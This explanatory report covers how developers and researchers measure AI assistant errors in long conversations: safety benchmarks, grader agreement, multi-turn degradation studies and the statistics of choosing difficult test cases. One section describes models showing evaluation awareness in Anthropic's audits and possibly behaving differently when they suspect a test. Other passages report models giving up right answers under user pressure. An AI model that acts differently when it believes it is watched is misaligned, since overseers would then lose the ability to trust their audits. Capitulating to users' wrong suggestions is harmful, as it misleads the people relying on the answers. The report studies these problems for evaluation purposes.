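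OpenAI's standard tests check whether the final response violates its policies. For the dynamic benchmarks, OpenAI grades every response and reports the share that comply. This share is one minus what this report calls the response-level error rate, although the phrase "whether any assistant response violates policy" in the same passage could suggest a conversation-level measure.

The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose the danger in a conversation of 20 responses becomes clear only just before the fifteenth. A model that gives 14 safe responses and then six unsafe ones has a dynamic score of 70%, although it failed every time the danger was clear. A standard test of the final response would give it 0%. If the model instead gives one unsafe response in the middle and then recovers, its dynamic score is 95% and the standard test gives it 100%. The dynamic score reflects errors that a test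 of the final response would miss, but easy early turns can raise it a lot. Also publishing the share of conversations with at least one violation would solve most of this problem.

The description of the benchmarks leaves out how many conversations OpenAI ran, how long they were, which model played the user, and how independent the test is from the model's training. OpenAI writes that the simulations "have enabled continued improvements in safety performance", so it evidently uses the results during development. A model could then become good at handling this simulator without becoming equally good with people.

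OpenAI takes more precautions against this in its jailbreak tests. In the multi-turn version, an automated attacker reads each response and adjusts its strategy, and OpenAI kept these attackers out of the model's training. The scoring is also stricter, because the attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and a single unsafe answer counts as failure, much as pass^k requires success in all k runs. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist all 50 in a set of 50 only about 61% of the time.

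OpenAI continued to use the dynamic benchmarks in its October documents for other models in the series, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These documents also report results for a newer test, MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and used broad criteria, which left out ordinary stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else.

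The scores, like those from OpenAI's other difficult tests, are not estimates of error rates in live use. OpenAI also runs its standard safety tests without ChatGPT's additional safeguards.

### Danger that shows only across messages

A conversation can be dangerous even if no single message in it is. For example, a user may describe a grievance against a colleague, ask an hour later what time the office is empty, and then ask about a weapon. A test of such a case has to include the whole sequence, and a model that judges only the last message will fail it.

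OpenAI's May 2026 update, the source of the 50% improvement in long conversations, included tests of this kind for single long conversations and for several separate ones. The tests measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. OpenAI published four gains, and did not state for any of them whether it was relative or in percentage points. The table shows the highest level from which each could have started:

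| Test | Reported gain | Highest starting level if the gain is relative | Highest starting level if it is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

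Under either interpretation, the models had been failing to give at least a quarter of the intended safe responses in three of the four tests. The small gain for harm to others in single conversations could mean that the model already handled these cases well or that the update helped little.

The multi-conversation results are for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. A different model writes the short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to the next. If a note is missing or wrong, the assistant may fail even if its judgment is sound. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that most notes had a minor flaw, or that about five in six were perfect and one in six got the lowest possible score. The second case would be much worse for the users affected.

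More caution could also make the assistant worse in ordinary conversations, where a note about an old crisis might lead it to treat a harmless question as a warning sign. OpenAI tested for this and found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports further tests on self-harm and violence in which harmful intent becomes clear only from the wider conversation. OpenAI also ran these tests with the safety notes, and GPT-6 Astra improved significantly on all of them.

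### Anthropic's tests and audits

Anthropic also distinguishes between single-turn and multi-turn results in its system cards. In June 2026, it reported updating its tests on tracking and surveillance to keep its multi-turn evaluations in line with new threats and adversarial behaviour. It described Claude Sonnet 5's overall performance on safeguards as comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A month later, in the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model performed comparably to its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, in tests covering Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety and bias.

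Updating a test keeps it relevant, but new scores can then be soundly compared only between models tested on the same version, not with scores the developer published earlier. OpenAI gives a similar warning in the GPT-6 Astra card because its policies, graders and datasets change between releases.

A result is also specific to a particular configuration of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards, so a conversation that is safe with one could go differently with the other.

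Anthropic also uses simulated scenarios in its automated behavioural audits, which look for misaligned behaviour more generally. As in any simulation, the model may notice that the situation is artificial. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a grader scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or higher means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

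cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit results are too optimistic, and a 43% share leaves room for a large effect. But the model could also take more risks in a scenario that it considers fictional. The audits are not tests of ordinary long conversations, so the 43% can't be carried over to those. It is still a good reason to check for the same effect whenever a model plays the user.

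### Who decides what is an error

Large tests nearly always use a language model as the grader, because clinicians can't read a million messages. Testers then have people grade a sample and check how often their grades match the model's.

Percentages of agreement are easy to overrate, because two graders who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

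*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, describes a test of how models affect their users. The test contains 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, six for each model on each of its 809 measures. The majority of the human experts agreed with the model grader in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. This gave a kappa of 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement was therefore about 50%, and the grader achieved two thirds of the possible improvement over it.

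The 71–77% agreement among clinicians in OpenAI's October 2025 study is a little lower, but how far it exceeds chance depends on how often the clinicians judged responses undesirable. If they judged half of the responses undesirable, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be about 0.42–0.54. If they judged a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be about 0.09–0.28.

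These figures also don't show that the model grader is more consistent than the clinicians. The ImpactBench comparison uses the experts' majority opinion, which varies less than any one expert's. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The material was different too, and it may be harder to judge whether a response to someone in distress is good enough.

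If two clinicians disagree about 25% of responses, the error rates they report can differ by up to 25 percentage points. The rates can also be identical, if each clinician flags the same number of responses that the other accepts. The percentage of agreement doesn't distinguish between these cases, so testers should also publish the error rate each grader reports. When models score 95% or more, the choice of grader could affect the score more than the choice of model.

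Comparisons between models are more robust, since a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict with all of them. The comparison can still be skewed if the grader rewards something that one model does more often. HealthBench awards points to responses that meet criteria about health advice, which gives longer responses more chances to score, so OpenAI deducts points for length. On the professional version, GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 3,818 characters and dropped from 57.2 to 51.8 after the adjustment, while GPT-6 Astra wrote 3,185 and dropped from 68.2 to 64.7. The adjustment widened the gap from 11 points to almost 13.

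When real errors are rare, most of the errors that a fairly accurate grader flags can still be false alarms. This is a bigger problem in live use than on difficult tests, where errors are more common.

### Grading a long conversation as a whole

Some errors are hard to find in any single response. For example, an assistant might send a user kind, reasonable messages of sympathy every evening for a month but never mention that the user has stopped seeing friends. The conversation as a whole has gone wrong, but a grader that checks each message separately against a policy may not detect the problem.

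Testers can instead show the grader the entire conversation, but hindsight can then bias its judgment. If the user reveals in the last message that they have been planning suicide, the grader may condemn an earlier response that was sensible given what the assistant knew. A careful test therefore needs to grade individual responses using only the turns before them, and to use the full conversation, with separate criteria, to grade whether the assistant missed a pattern.

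Grading each response with its own history requires much more reading, because the grader rereads the beginning of the conversation every time. For 20 responses, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 exchanges instead of 20, and for 100 responses it reads 5,050 instead of 100. A grader that is a language model may also overlook details in a long text, just as the assistant may. If the grader's accuracy falls with length, an apparent change in the assistant's error rate could be a change in the grader's. Testers can check for this by having people grade the same conversations and reporting how often they agree with the grader separately for short and long ones.

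Graders can also score risk after every turn. SIM-VAIL, an audit described by the University of Oxford, does this for simulated users with different psychological vulnerabilities and aims. Its researchers published the conversations so that others can follow how the risks developed. Its lead author, Veith Weilnhammer, argues that no single score can capture safety, which depends on who the user is and how the conversation develops. Scores for each turn show whether an assistant was careless from the start or became so gradually. SIM-VAIL is a deliberate stress test, so its scores describe how conversations go wrong under pressure.

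## Whether assistants make more errors as conversations get longer

Researchers can't easily tell from records of real conversations whether length causes errors. People may keep talking because their problem is hard or because the first answers were wrong, so late responses could contain more errors even if length did no harm. Researchers therefore run experiments in which a model does the same task in a short conversation and a longer one. They count wrong answers and failed tasks as errors, but not unsafe responses.

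A longer conversation changes several things at once. The model has more text to read, and the information it needs may arrive gradually. The history also contains the model's own earlier responses, some of them wrong, and the user has more chances to talk the model out of a right answer. Few experiments separate these causes completely, but comparing the experiments gives a fairly good idea of which causes matter most.

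### Instructions that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known of these experiments. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, according to *Lost in Conversation*, Microsoft's page for the paper's test software.

Laban and colleagues took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each one into small pieces of information. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, started with the general aim and then revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fit the conversation best. The tested model was not told that more information would follow.

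One example is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. In the version split across several messages, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. In the next messages, the user adds that the fight is against his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes.

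The correct answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour, leaving Jay with a net gain of 12. An assistant that answers before it is told about the melting will probably say three hours, and it then has to discard that result. If it adjusts the result instead, it might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, and wrongly answer 4.2 hours. In a real example from the study, a small Llama model was asked about the calories in a bakery's pastries, made up four kinds of pastry in its first response, and eventually reported the calories of only one kind.

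The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for other software, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. The first four were marked pass or fail. In these, the assistant could make several attempts, and the conversation ended as soon as it got the answer right. The other two were scored from 0 to 100. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each version, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

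Rewording an instruction could itself make it harder, so they also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test:

| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
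| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores averaged 39% lower when models received the instructions one piece at a time instead of all at once, a relative drop like a fall from 90 to 55. When the same pieces came in one message, scores were about 5% lower than with the original instructions, so little of the loss came from the rewording. Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came separately. The strongest models lost about as much as the weakest, and the two that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

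### Lower ability or less consistency

Laban and colleagues used three measures to find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent. For each instruction, they took the scores S from the ten runs and calculated:

- average performance = the mean of S
- aptitude = the 90th percentile of S
- unreliability = the 90th percentile of S − the 10th percentile of S

They then averaged each measure over all instructions. Aptitude is roughly how well a model does on its good runs, and unreliability is the gap in performance between its good and bad runs.

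Suppose a model averages 60% on ten tasks. If it always solves six of the tasks and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves each of nine tasks in six or seven of every ten runs and never solves the tenth, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

Giving the instruction in separate pieces reduced reliability much more than aptitude. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction scored about 50 points apart.

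The rise in unreliability is part of the same problem as the lower average. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds 95% of the time has an unreliability of only about 10, while one that succeeds 65% of the time has an unreliability of about 90, because its successes are mixed with more failures. The extra failures are spread over many tasks the models can do, rather than concentrated on a few they can't, so a second attempt has a good chance of working.

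Making the models less random did not solve the problem. Developers can lower a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 when it received complete instructions at once and about 30 when it received them in pieces, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Models are slightly random even at this setting, and one different word early in a conversation can change everything that follows.

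Repeating earlier instructions recovered part of the performance GPT-4o lost when they were split across messages. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, it averaged 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 with split instructions. The average rose to 76.6 when the user restated all the pieces in an extra final message, and to 65.3 when every message repeated the earlier pieces.

The extra final message contained everything GPT-4o needed, in almost the same form as the single-message list, on which it averaged 90.9. The remaining gap of 14 points probably comes mostly from the conversation before that message.

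### Newer models

The newest of the 15 models date from spring 2025 and are now well out of date. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026), Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found an average drop of 33% instead of 39%. Some lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The article describes the drop as relative to performance when the model gets all the pieces in one message. If the 33% uses that baseline, the comparable figure for the older models is about 36%, and the improvement is only half as large as it seems.

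Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) independently repeated the four pass-or-fail tasks in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They ran each instruction five times and revealed its pieces in a fixed, logical order. The table shows averages over the four tasks.

| Model | Complete instruction | One piece at a time | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 38% |
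| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 36% |

GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, when given tasks in separate pieces. Its score on Python tasks fell by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with the small losses The Decoder reported for some models. Liu and colleagues group GPT-5.2 with standard models rather than reasoning models, so they may have run it with little or no reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which does reason, had its score fall by only 20% on Python tasks but by more than half on database queries and software commands.

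Both repeats predate the GPT-6 generation, and newer models could do much better, because training can remove a large part of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way to train a model to wait until it has the missing information, then answer as it would have answered the complete instruction. This raised the score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 44.7% to 71.7% when the instruction was given in separate pieces. A developer that uses a similar method could greatly change how its assistant behaves in long conversations from one version to the next.

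### The effect of length alone

Some of Laban and colleagues' results suggest that length is not the main cause. They rewrote 31 instructions to spread the same information over one to eight messages. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with two messages than with one, and further splitting made little difference. If length were the main cause, the models should have been considerably less reliable with eight messages than with two.

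They also found that splitting didn't harm one task, translating ten German sentences. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well when the user supplied the sentences two at a time as when they received all ten at once. Earlier translations stayed correct when new sentences arrived, so the models could add to their work without revising it.

These conversations are all fairly short. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) tested length more directly with 999 factual yes/no questions from the BoolQ dataset. Each question came either at the start of a conversation or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 earlier turns. No question depended on the earlier turns, and the model was allowed to answer that it didn't know.

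The earlier conversation consisted of procedural remarks unrelated to the question, discussion of related topics, vague discussion of made-up terms, or the same vague discussion with hints towards the wrong answer.

For the three small open models in the test, longer conversations usually didn't reduce accuracy and often improved it. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose with length in all four forms. DeepSeek 7B also improved in most cases, but it had a lot of room to improve because it started with only 14% of answers correct.

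The clear exception was Qwen2.5 7B, which became less accurate and less cautious in longer conversations, but only when they contained misleading hints. By the study's estimates, 20 more turns of these hints cut the model's odds of giving a right rather than a wrong answer by about a quarter, and its odds of answering that it didn't know, rather than answering wrongly, by about three quarters.

In Şenol's 100-turn stock-keeping experiment, accuracy collapsed within 20 turns, which seems to contradict this, but the questions depended on everything that had happened before, such as every delivery to a warehouse and every transfer out of it. In conversations where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the full history and 82–86% with a correct summary of the current stock. The models could evidently still answer questions late in a conversation when given the current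 stock, but they could not reliably work it out from the full record.

Because the number of updates grows with the length of the text, length alone may not have caused the collapse. The models tested were also fairly weak. Gemma 4 31B, a stronger model, did so well on single questions that no level on Şenol's difficulty scale was hard enough for it, and it wasn't part of the 100-turn test.

### The model's own earlier responses

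Şenol also ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of a model's own responses. It used 48 of Laban and colleagues' maths problems, each usually split into about six pieces. The user sent the same pieces one at a time in both versions, but the model saw the full conversation in one and only the user's messages in the other.

| Model | Solved with its own responses visible | Solved without them |
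|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 6% | 35% |

The difference for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be chance, but the other two differences are not. Without its own responses, GPT-4o-mini did about as well as it had on complete maths problems in Laban and colleagues' test, where it solved 88%. Receiving the information in pieces therefore seems to have done little to lower its score, and the drop came from its responses along the way.

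Even correct earlier responses could lead to errors. Mistral 7B had often responded, correctly, that it needed more information. With these responses in the history, it tended to respond the same way after receiving the last piece of information, when it had everything it needed.

Answering too early is probably a bigger problem for most models. Laban and colleagues grouped conversations on the Python and maths tasks by when the assistant first attempted a complete answer. The average score was 31 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it came in the last fifth. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, since the instructions that lead a model to answer early may also be harder. But the models' later answers contained signs of the earlier ones. Even their correct programs were 27% longer than those they wrote from complete instructions.

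Liu and colleagues explain the loss differently. In their view, models solve the problem they have understood, but they misunderstand what the user wants because people express themselves incompletely and in their own ways. They write the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, as a sum over everything the user might intend, I:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Liu and colleagues distinguish a model's ability to carry out a task it has understood from its ability to infer the task from the conversation. They argue that only the ability to infer the task gets worse in long conversations, and that larger models can't fix this because the conversation lacks the necessary information.

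That last step doesn't fit the test they used. By the final message, the user has given every piece of the request, and models do well when they receive the same pieces as a list. Liu and colleagues' own remedy also shows that the conversation contains the necessary information. A second model rewrites the conversation as one complete request, following rules drawn from five examples per task, and this raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5 to 72.6.

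In the published example of these rules, the second model must collect what the user has said and ignore the assistant's responses. Much of the gain may therefore come from removing the assistant's earlier guesses, which also helped in Şenol's experiment. The two explanations are compatible, because an early wrong guess about what the user wants is both a misunderstanding and an error that can carry over into later responses.

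### Earlier responses in real conversations

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect in real conversations. They took conversations from two public collections and had four models, including GPT-5.2, write new responses to the users' later messages. The models received either the full history or a reduced version, and GPT-5 judged which response was better.

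Responses were considerably worse when the models were given only the latest message instead of the full history, and slightly worse when they were given only the user's messages. When one-sentence summaries replaced the assistant's earlier responses, quality was often as good or better. In the main comparison, the earlier responses came from the original conversations. When Huang and colleagues let the models continue from their own responses instead, omitting those responses often made no difference to quality.

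Earlier responses therefore do much less harm in ordinary conversations than in the split maths problems, and users sometimes refer back to them. But earlier responses still cause some errors. Another model checked 729 responses by GPT-5.2 and flagged 14.3% for repeating a mistake from an earlier response or following that response instead of the user's latest instruction. For example, one user received code for visualising data and then asked for a different method, but the new code kept a setting that suited only the old one. Of the 150 conversations, 39% had at least one such problem.

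Huang and colleagues then tried to rule out length as the cause. They took 96 of the faulty responses, replaced the assistant's earlier responses with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 respond again. None of the new responses had the problem. That result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't repeat a mistake from a response it no longer sees. The test also doesn't show whether the unrelated text caused other kinds of error.

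### Pressure from the user

Users can also cause errors by suggesting wrong answers. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, using multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections and real clinical cases. In the ordinary version, the model sees all the options at once. In the conversational version, it first chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer. Each later message offers another wrong answer and asks whether the model wants to keep its answer or switch. The model fails the question if it switches even once.

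Across 17 models, accuracy was on average 14–17 percentage points lower in the conversations, depending on the set of questions, but the losses varied widely. GPT-5.2 lost only one to three points. Qwen 3 32B fell from 70% to 6% on one set and to about 13% on the other two, roughly what it would have scored by tossing a coin at every turn. Two smaller Qwen 3 models had almost identical results. Without these three models, the average loss is about 7–10 points.

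The models did worse when none of the options was right. In a second version, Guo and colleagues removed the right answer, so the model had to keep choosing "none of the above". GPT-5.2 did this to the end on 70% of questions in one set and 49% in the other two. Guo and colleagues report average losses of 32–37 points for this version, but the baseline figures in their table are identical to those for ordinary accuracy. The losses may therefore come from comparing two different abilities, and the final percentages are safer to use.

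A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly in both versions, but it would be a poor assistant. Guo and colleagues therefore also measured how often a model that had answered "none of the above" switched to the right answer when the user suggested it. On one set of exam questions, GPT-5.2 accepted 93% of right suggestions and 4% of wrong ones. Qwen 3 32B accepted nearly half of each, so whether it accepted a suggestion had almost nothing to do with whether the user was right.

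Even a neutral question can greatly change a model's accuracy. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) gave five models about 5,100 maths problems, half of them unsolvable, and then questioned each answer. On solvable problems, GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its right answers but also over 70% of its wrong ones. A version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected most of its wrong answers but abandoned many right ones. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell from 95% to about 57% after the question "Are you sure?"

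When asked to check its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its right answers to solvable problems and corrected only 12–24% of its wrong ones.

### Why the results differ

The effects range from none at all to a near-total collapse, mainly because the tests differ in what the model has to do with the earlier turns:

| Test | What the model must do with earlier turns | Effect of the longer conversation |
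|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Nothing | Mostly neutral or helpful |
| Translation in parts | Add to work that stays correct | None |
| Instructions in pieces | Combine the pieces and revise early answers | Scores 39% lower |
| 100-turn record keeping | Combine all updates | Accuracy falls from 60% to 10% |
| Medical suggestions | Keep a right answer against wrong alternatives | Close to none for GPT-5.2, very large for some others |

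Conversation length explains assistants' errors poorly. Giving an instruction in two pieces can cause more errors than having 20 turns before a question that doesn't depend on them.

In the medical results, errors compound over turns, so a lower score at the end doesn't show that the model has become easier to mislead.

The studies also seem to disagree about summaries, but the summaries they tested were very different. In Huang and colleagues' study, summaries worked as well as the full history or better, and in Şenol's they prevented the collapse. Liu and colleagues found that summarising raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6 to 54.7. Huang and colleagues shortened only the assistant's responses and kept the user's messages unchanged, while Şenol's summaries came from a program that always calculated the right state. When a model summarises a whole confused conversation, the summary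 can easily preserve the confusion.

### Ordinary conversations

People also give incomplete instructions outside these tests. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to pass on complete test questions through a chat interface gave all the details only 34% of the time. But the simulated users in these tests are unusually unhelpful. They reveal one small fact per message and, as Liu and colleagues point out, don't object when the assistant makes a false assumption. A real user who reads that Jay needs three hours may reply at once that this leaves out the melting.

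Many real messages also don't need the earlier conversation (36% of later user messages in Huang and colleagues' data), which makes them more like the yes/no questions than the split instructions. The 39% drop is therefore too high an estimate for an average message. It is more relevant to someone who develops a program, plan or document over many messages and keeps adding requirements.

For such users, the losses could be even larger than in the test. According to The Decoder, Laban expects this because real users also change their minds. The simulated user's requirements never contradict each other, and the assistant always has everything it needs by the end. Corrections from real users could reduce the losses, but Lachenmaier and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the assistant. Telling the assistant what is wrong probably works better than asking whether it is sure, because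 the objection then includes new information.

Users can also start again, which these tests don't allow. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the assistant to list everything the user has told it and taking that list to a new conversation. Their results support this advice, because models did almost as well with a list of all the pieces of an instruction as with the original instruction. The user should first check the list and remove anything the assistant has added.

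Restarting a conversation also affects how errors appear in live use. Huang and colleagues found real users who abandoned a conversation and opened a new one. If the second attempt succeeds, a conversation-level error rate counts one failure and one success, although the user got what they wanted. Users who leave as soon as an assistant starts making errors can also make the error rate at late turns look low, even if longer conversations make errors more likely.

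The evidence is thinnest for the conversations that caused the most public concern. These tests have clear right answers and at most 100 user messages, whereas a person in distress may talk to an assistant for months about things that have no single right answer. An assistant's earlier responses could well affect its later ones in these conversations too, for instance if it has agreed with a delusion and keeps building on it. But the percentages from the tests don't apply to such conversations, because they depend on the task and the model.

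## How choosing difficult cases changes the error rate

A test stops measuring progress once models pass nearly all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that by August 2025, recent models scored nearly perfectly on the company's standard test of requests for forbidden content, so the results no longer showed small changes in safety. OpenAI introduced a harder test and planned to stop publishing results from the old one.

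Tests of ability have the same problem. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of professional tasks, began with 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored too high on them for the test to tell the models apart. The final version contains only the groups of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst.

Difficult cases also make rare failures easier to measure. Suppose 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimates, and a model responds badly to 1% of those. Five in a million of its responses would then be such errors. If a new model halved this rate, a tester would need about nine million randomly chosen responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With difficult cases on which the old model fails 20% of the time and the new one 10%, about 200 responses from each would be enough.

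Bowman and Dahl (2021) made a similar point about accurate models in general in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* Raising accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as raising it from 80% to 81%, but they estimated that detecting the smaller improvement takes about a hundred times as many cases. The standard formula for two independent samples gives a factor of only about 12, which is still a lot of extra work if experts have to check every case.

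Choosing difficult cases affects the error rate in the same way whether the errors are unsafe responses, as in most of OpenAI's tests below, or wrong answers, as in most of the research.

### Kinds of difficult case

Developers call cases "difficult" or "challenging" for quite different reasons:

| Kind of case | Why it is in the test | What the error rate depends on, besides the model's general quality |
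|---|---|---|
| Severe | A bad response could do serious harm | Which harmful situations the test covers |
| Adversarial | A person or model wrote it to cause a failure | The adversary's skill, and the model it practised on |
| Earlier failure | An earlier model responded badly | How similar the tested model is to the earlier one |
| User-flagged | A user reported an error in an earlier model's response | That similarity, and which errors users notice |

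A severe case can be easy for a model to handle. If a user writes that they have just taken an overdose, most current models will probably tell them to call for help. A random sample of such conversations from live use would give an unbiased estimate of the error rate for that situation, because nobody chose them based on how a model responded. The other kinds of case are usually chosen because some model failed on them, so the results depend on which model that was.

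One test can combine several kinds of difficult cases. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its mental health tests focus on "especially difficult or high-risk scenarios" and that it had "adversarially selected" the examples. A developer can adversarially select examples from ordinary users' conversations, so the term doesn't necessarily mean that an adversary wrote them.

### What selection does to the average

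An error rate is an average of failure probabilities, weighted by how often each case appears:

error rate = Σ w(c) × e(c)

Here w(c) is case c's share of the test, and e(c) is the probability that the model fails on it. In a representative sample, the weights match live use. Selecting difficult cases leaves every e(c) unchanged but sets the weights of the discarded cases to zero and increases the other weights.

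Suppose a model faces 10,000 equally common cases. It fails 0.1% of the time on 9,900 of them and 30% of the time on the other 100. Its true error rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 0.4%.

The developer runs each case once and keeps the ones that fail, about 40 in all, with 30 from the weak spots and ten from the rest. The model's error rate on these cases is 100% at selection, but when the developer runs the same model on them again, it fails on only about nine, or 23%. The ten other cases failed by chance and will almost certainly pass the second time, and even the cases from the weak spots pass 70% of the time.

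Cases selected for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when measured again, because the first result was partly chance. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A developer that compared a new model's results with the old model's original failures would find an improvement of 77 percentage points even if the two models were identical. To avoid this, the developer has to rerun the old model as well.

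The 23% is still almost 60 times the true error rate, and it depends on the rule for keeping cases:

| Cases the developer keeps | Number of cases | Error rate when the same model runs again |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Failed in a single run | 40 | 23% |
| Failed at least once in 5 runs | 133 | 19% |
| Failed at least once in 20 runs | 296 | 10% |
| Failed in both of 2 runs | 9 | 30% |

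Using more runs to search for failures makes the selected set easier here, because the extra runs add more cases that failed by chance than cases the model often gets wrong. The same model and the same original cases can therefore lead to a published error rate of 10% or 30%.

If the developer keeps every case that fails in a single run, the expected error rate on a second run is

μ + σ² / μ

where μ is the true error rate and σ² is the variance of the failure probabilities across cases. If the model were equally likely to fail on every case, σ² would be zero and selection would change nothing. The more its failures concentrate on a few cases, the further the result rises above the true rate.

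### A new model on an old model's failures

Suppose a new model has the same true error rate of 0.4%, but its 100 weak spots are different cases. On the old model's 40 failures, the new model fails only about 0.2% of the time, while the old model fails 23% of the time. The new model therefore looks more than a hundred times better, although users would see just as many errors.

A worse model can also look better. If a model fails 30% of the time on 1,300 cases, none of which are among the old model's weak spots, and 0.1% of the time on the rest, its true error rate is about 4%. That is ten times the old model's rate, but it fails only about 1% of the time on the 40 selected cases.

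Real models probably share many weak spots, especially if the same company trained them on similar data. A new model that shared half of the old one's would fail on about 11% of the selected cases. In general, its expected error rate on the set is

ν + Cov(e, f) / μ

where ν is the new model's true error rate, f(c) is its failure probability on each case, and Cov(e, f) is the covariance of the two models' failure probabilities. The covariance is high when both models tend to fail on the same cases. In these examples it affects the score far more than ν does.

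A small number of runs can miss many of the prompts on which a model sometimes fails. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two small models on 5,694 prompts from the safety test AIRBench, running each prompt five times in one experiment and 150 times in another. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses was nearly the same in both experiments (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. A developer who built a test from the failures in the first experiment would have missed half of the prompts that produced unsafe responses in the second.

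The missed prompts were partly predictable. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a statistical model on the results of the five runs and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The tenth ranked riskiest contained a quarter of the prompts that failed later. Developers can therefore find more difficult cases by looking for prompts similar to known failures, but adding them makes the set even less like a random sample.

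*LivingArena* (2026), in which language models write questions for each other, provides evidence that weak spots extend beyond individual questions. After failing in a subject area, models failed on 31.4% of new questions in that area from the same questioner, compared with 7.1% of control questions. With questions from a different source, the figures were 18.3% and 3.6%. The first failures were therefore not due to chance alone, but the models still answered most of the new questions correctly.

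### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

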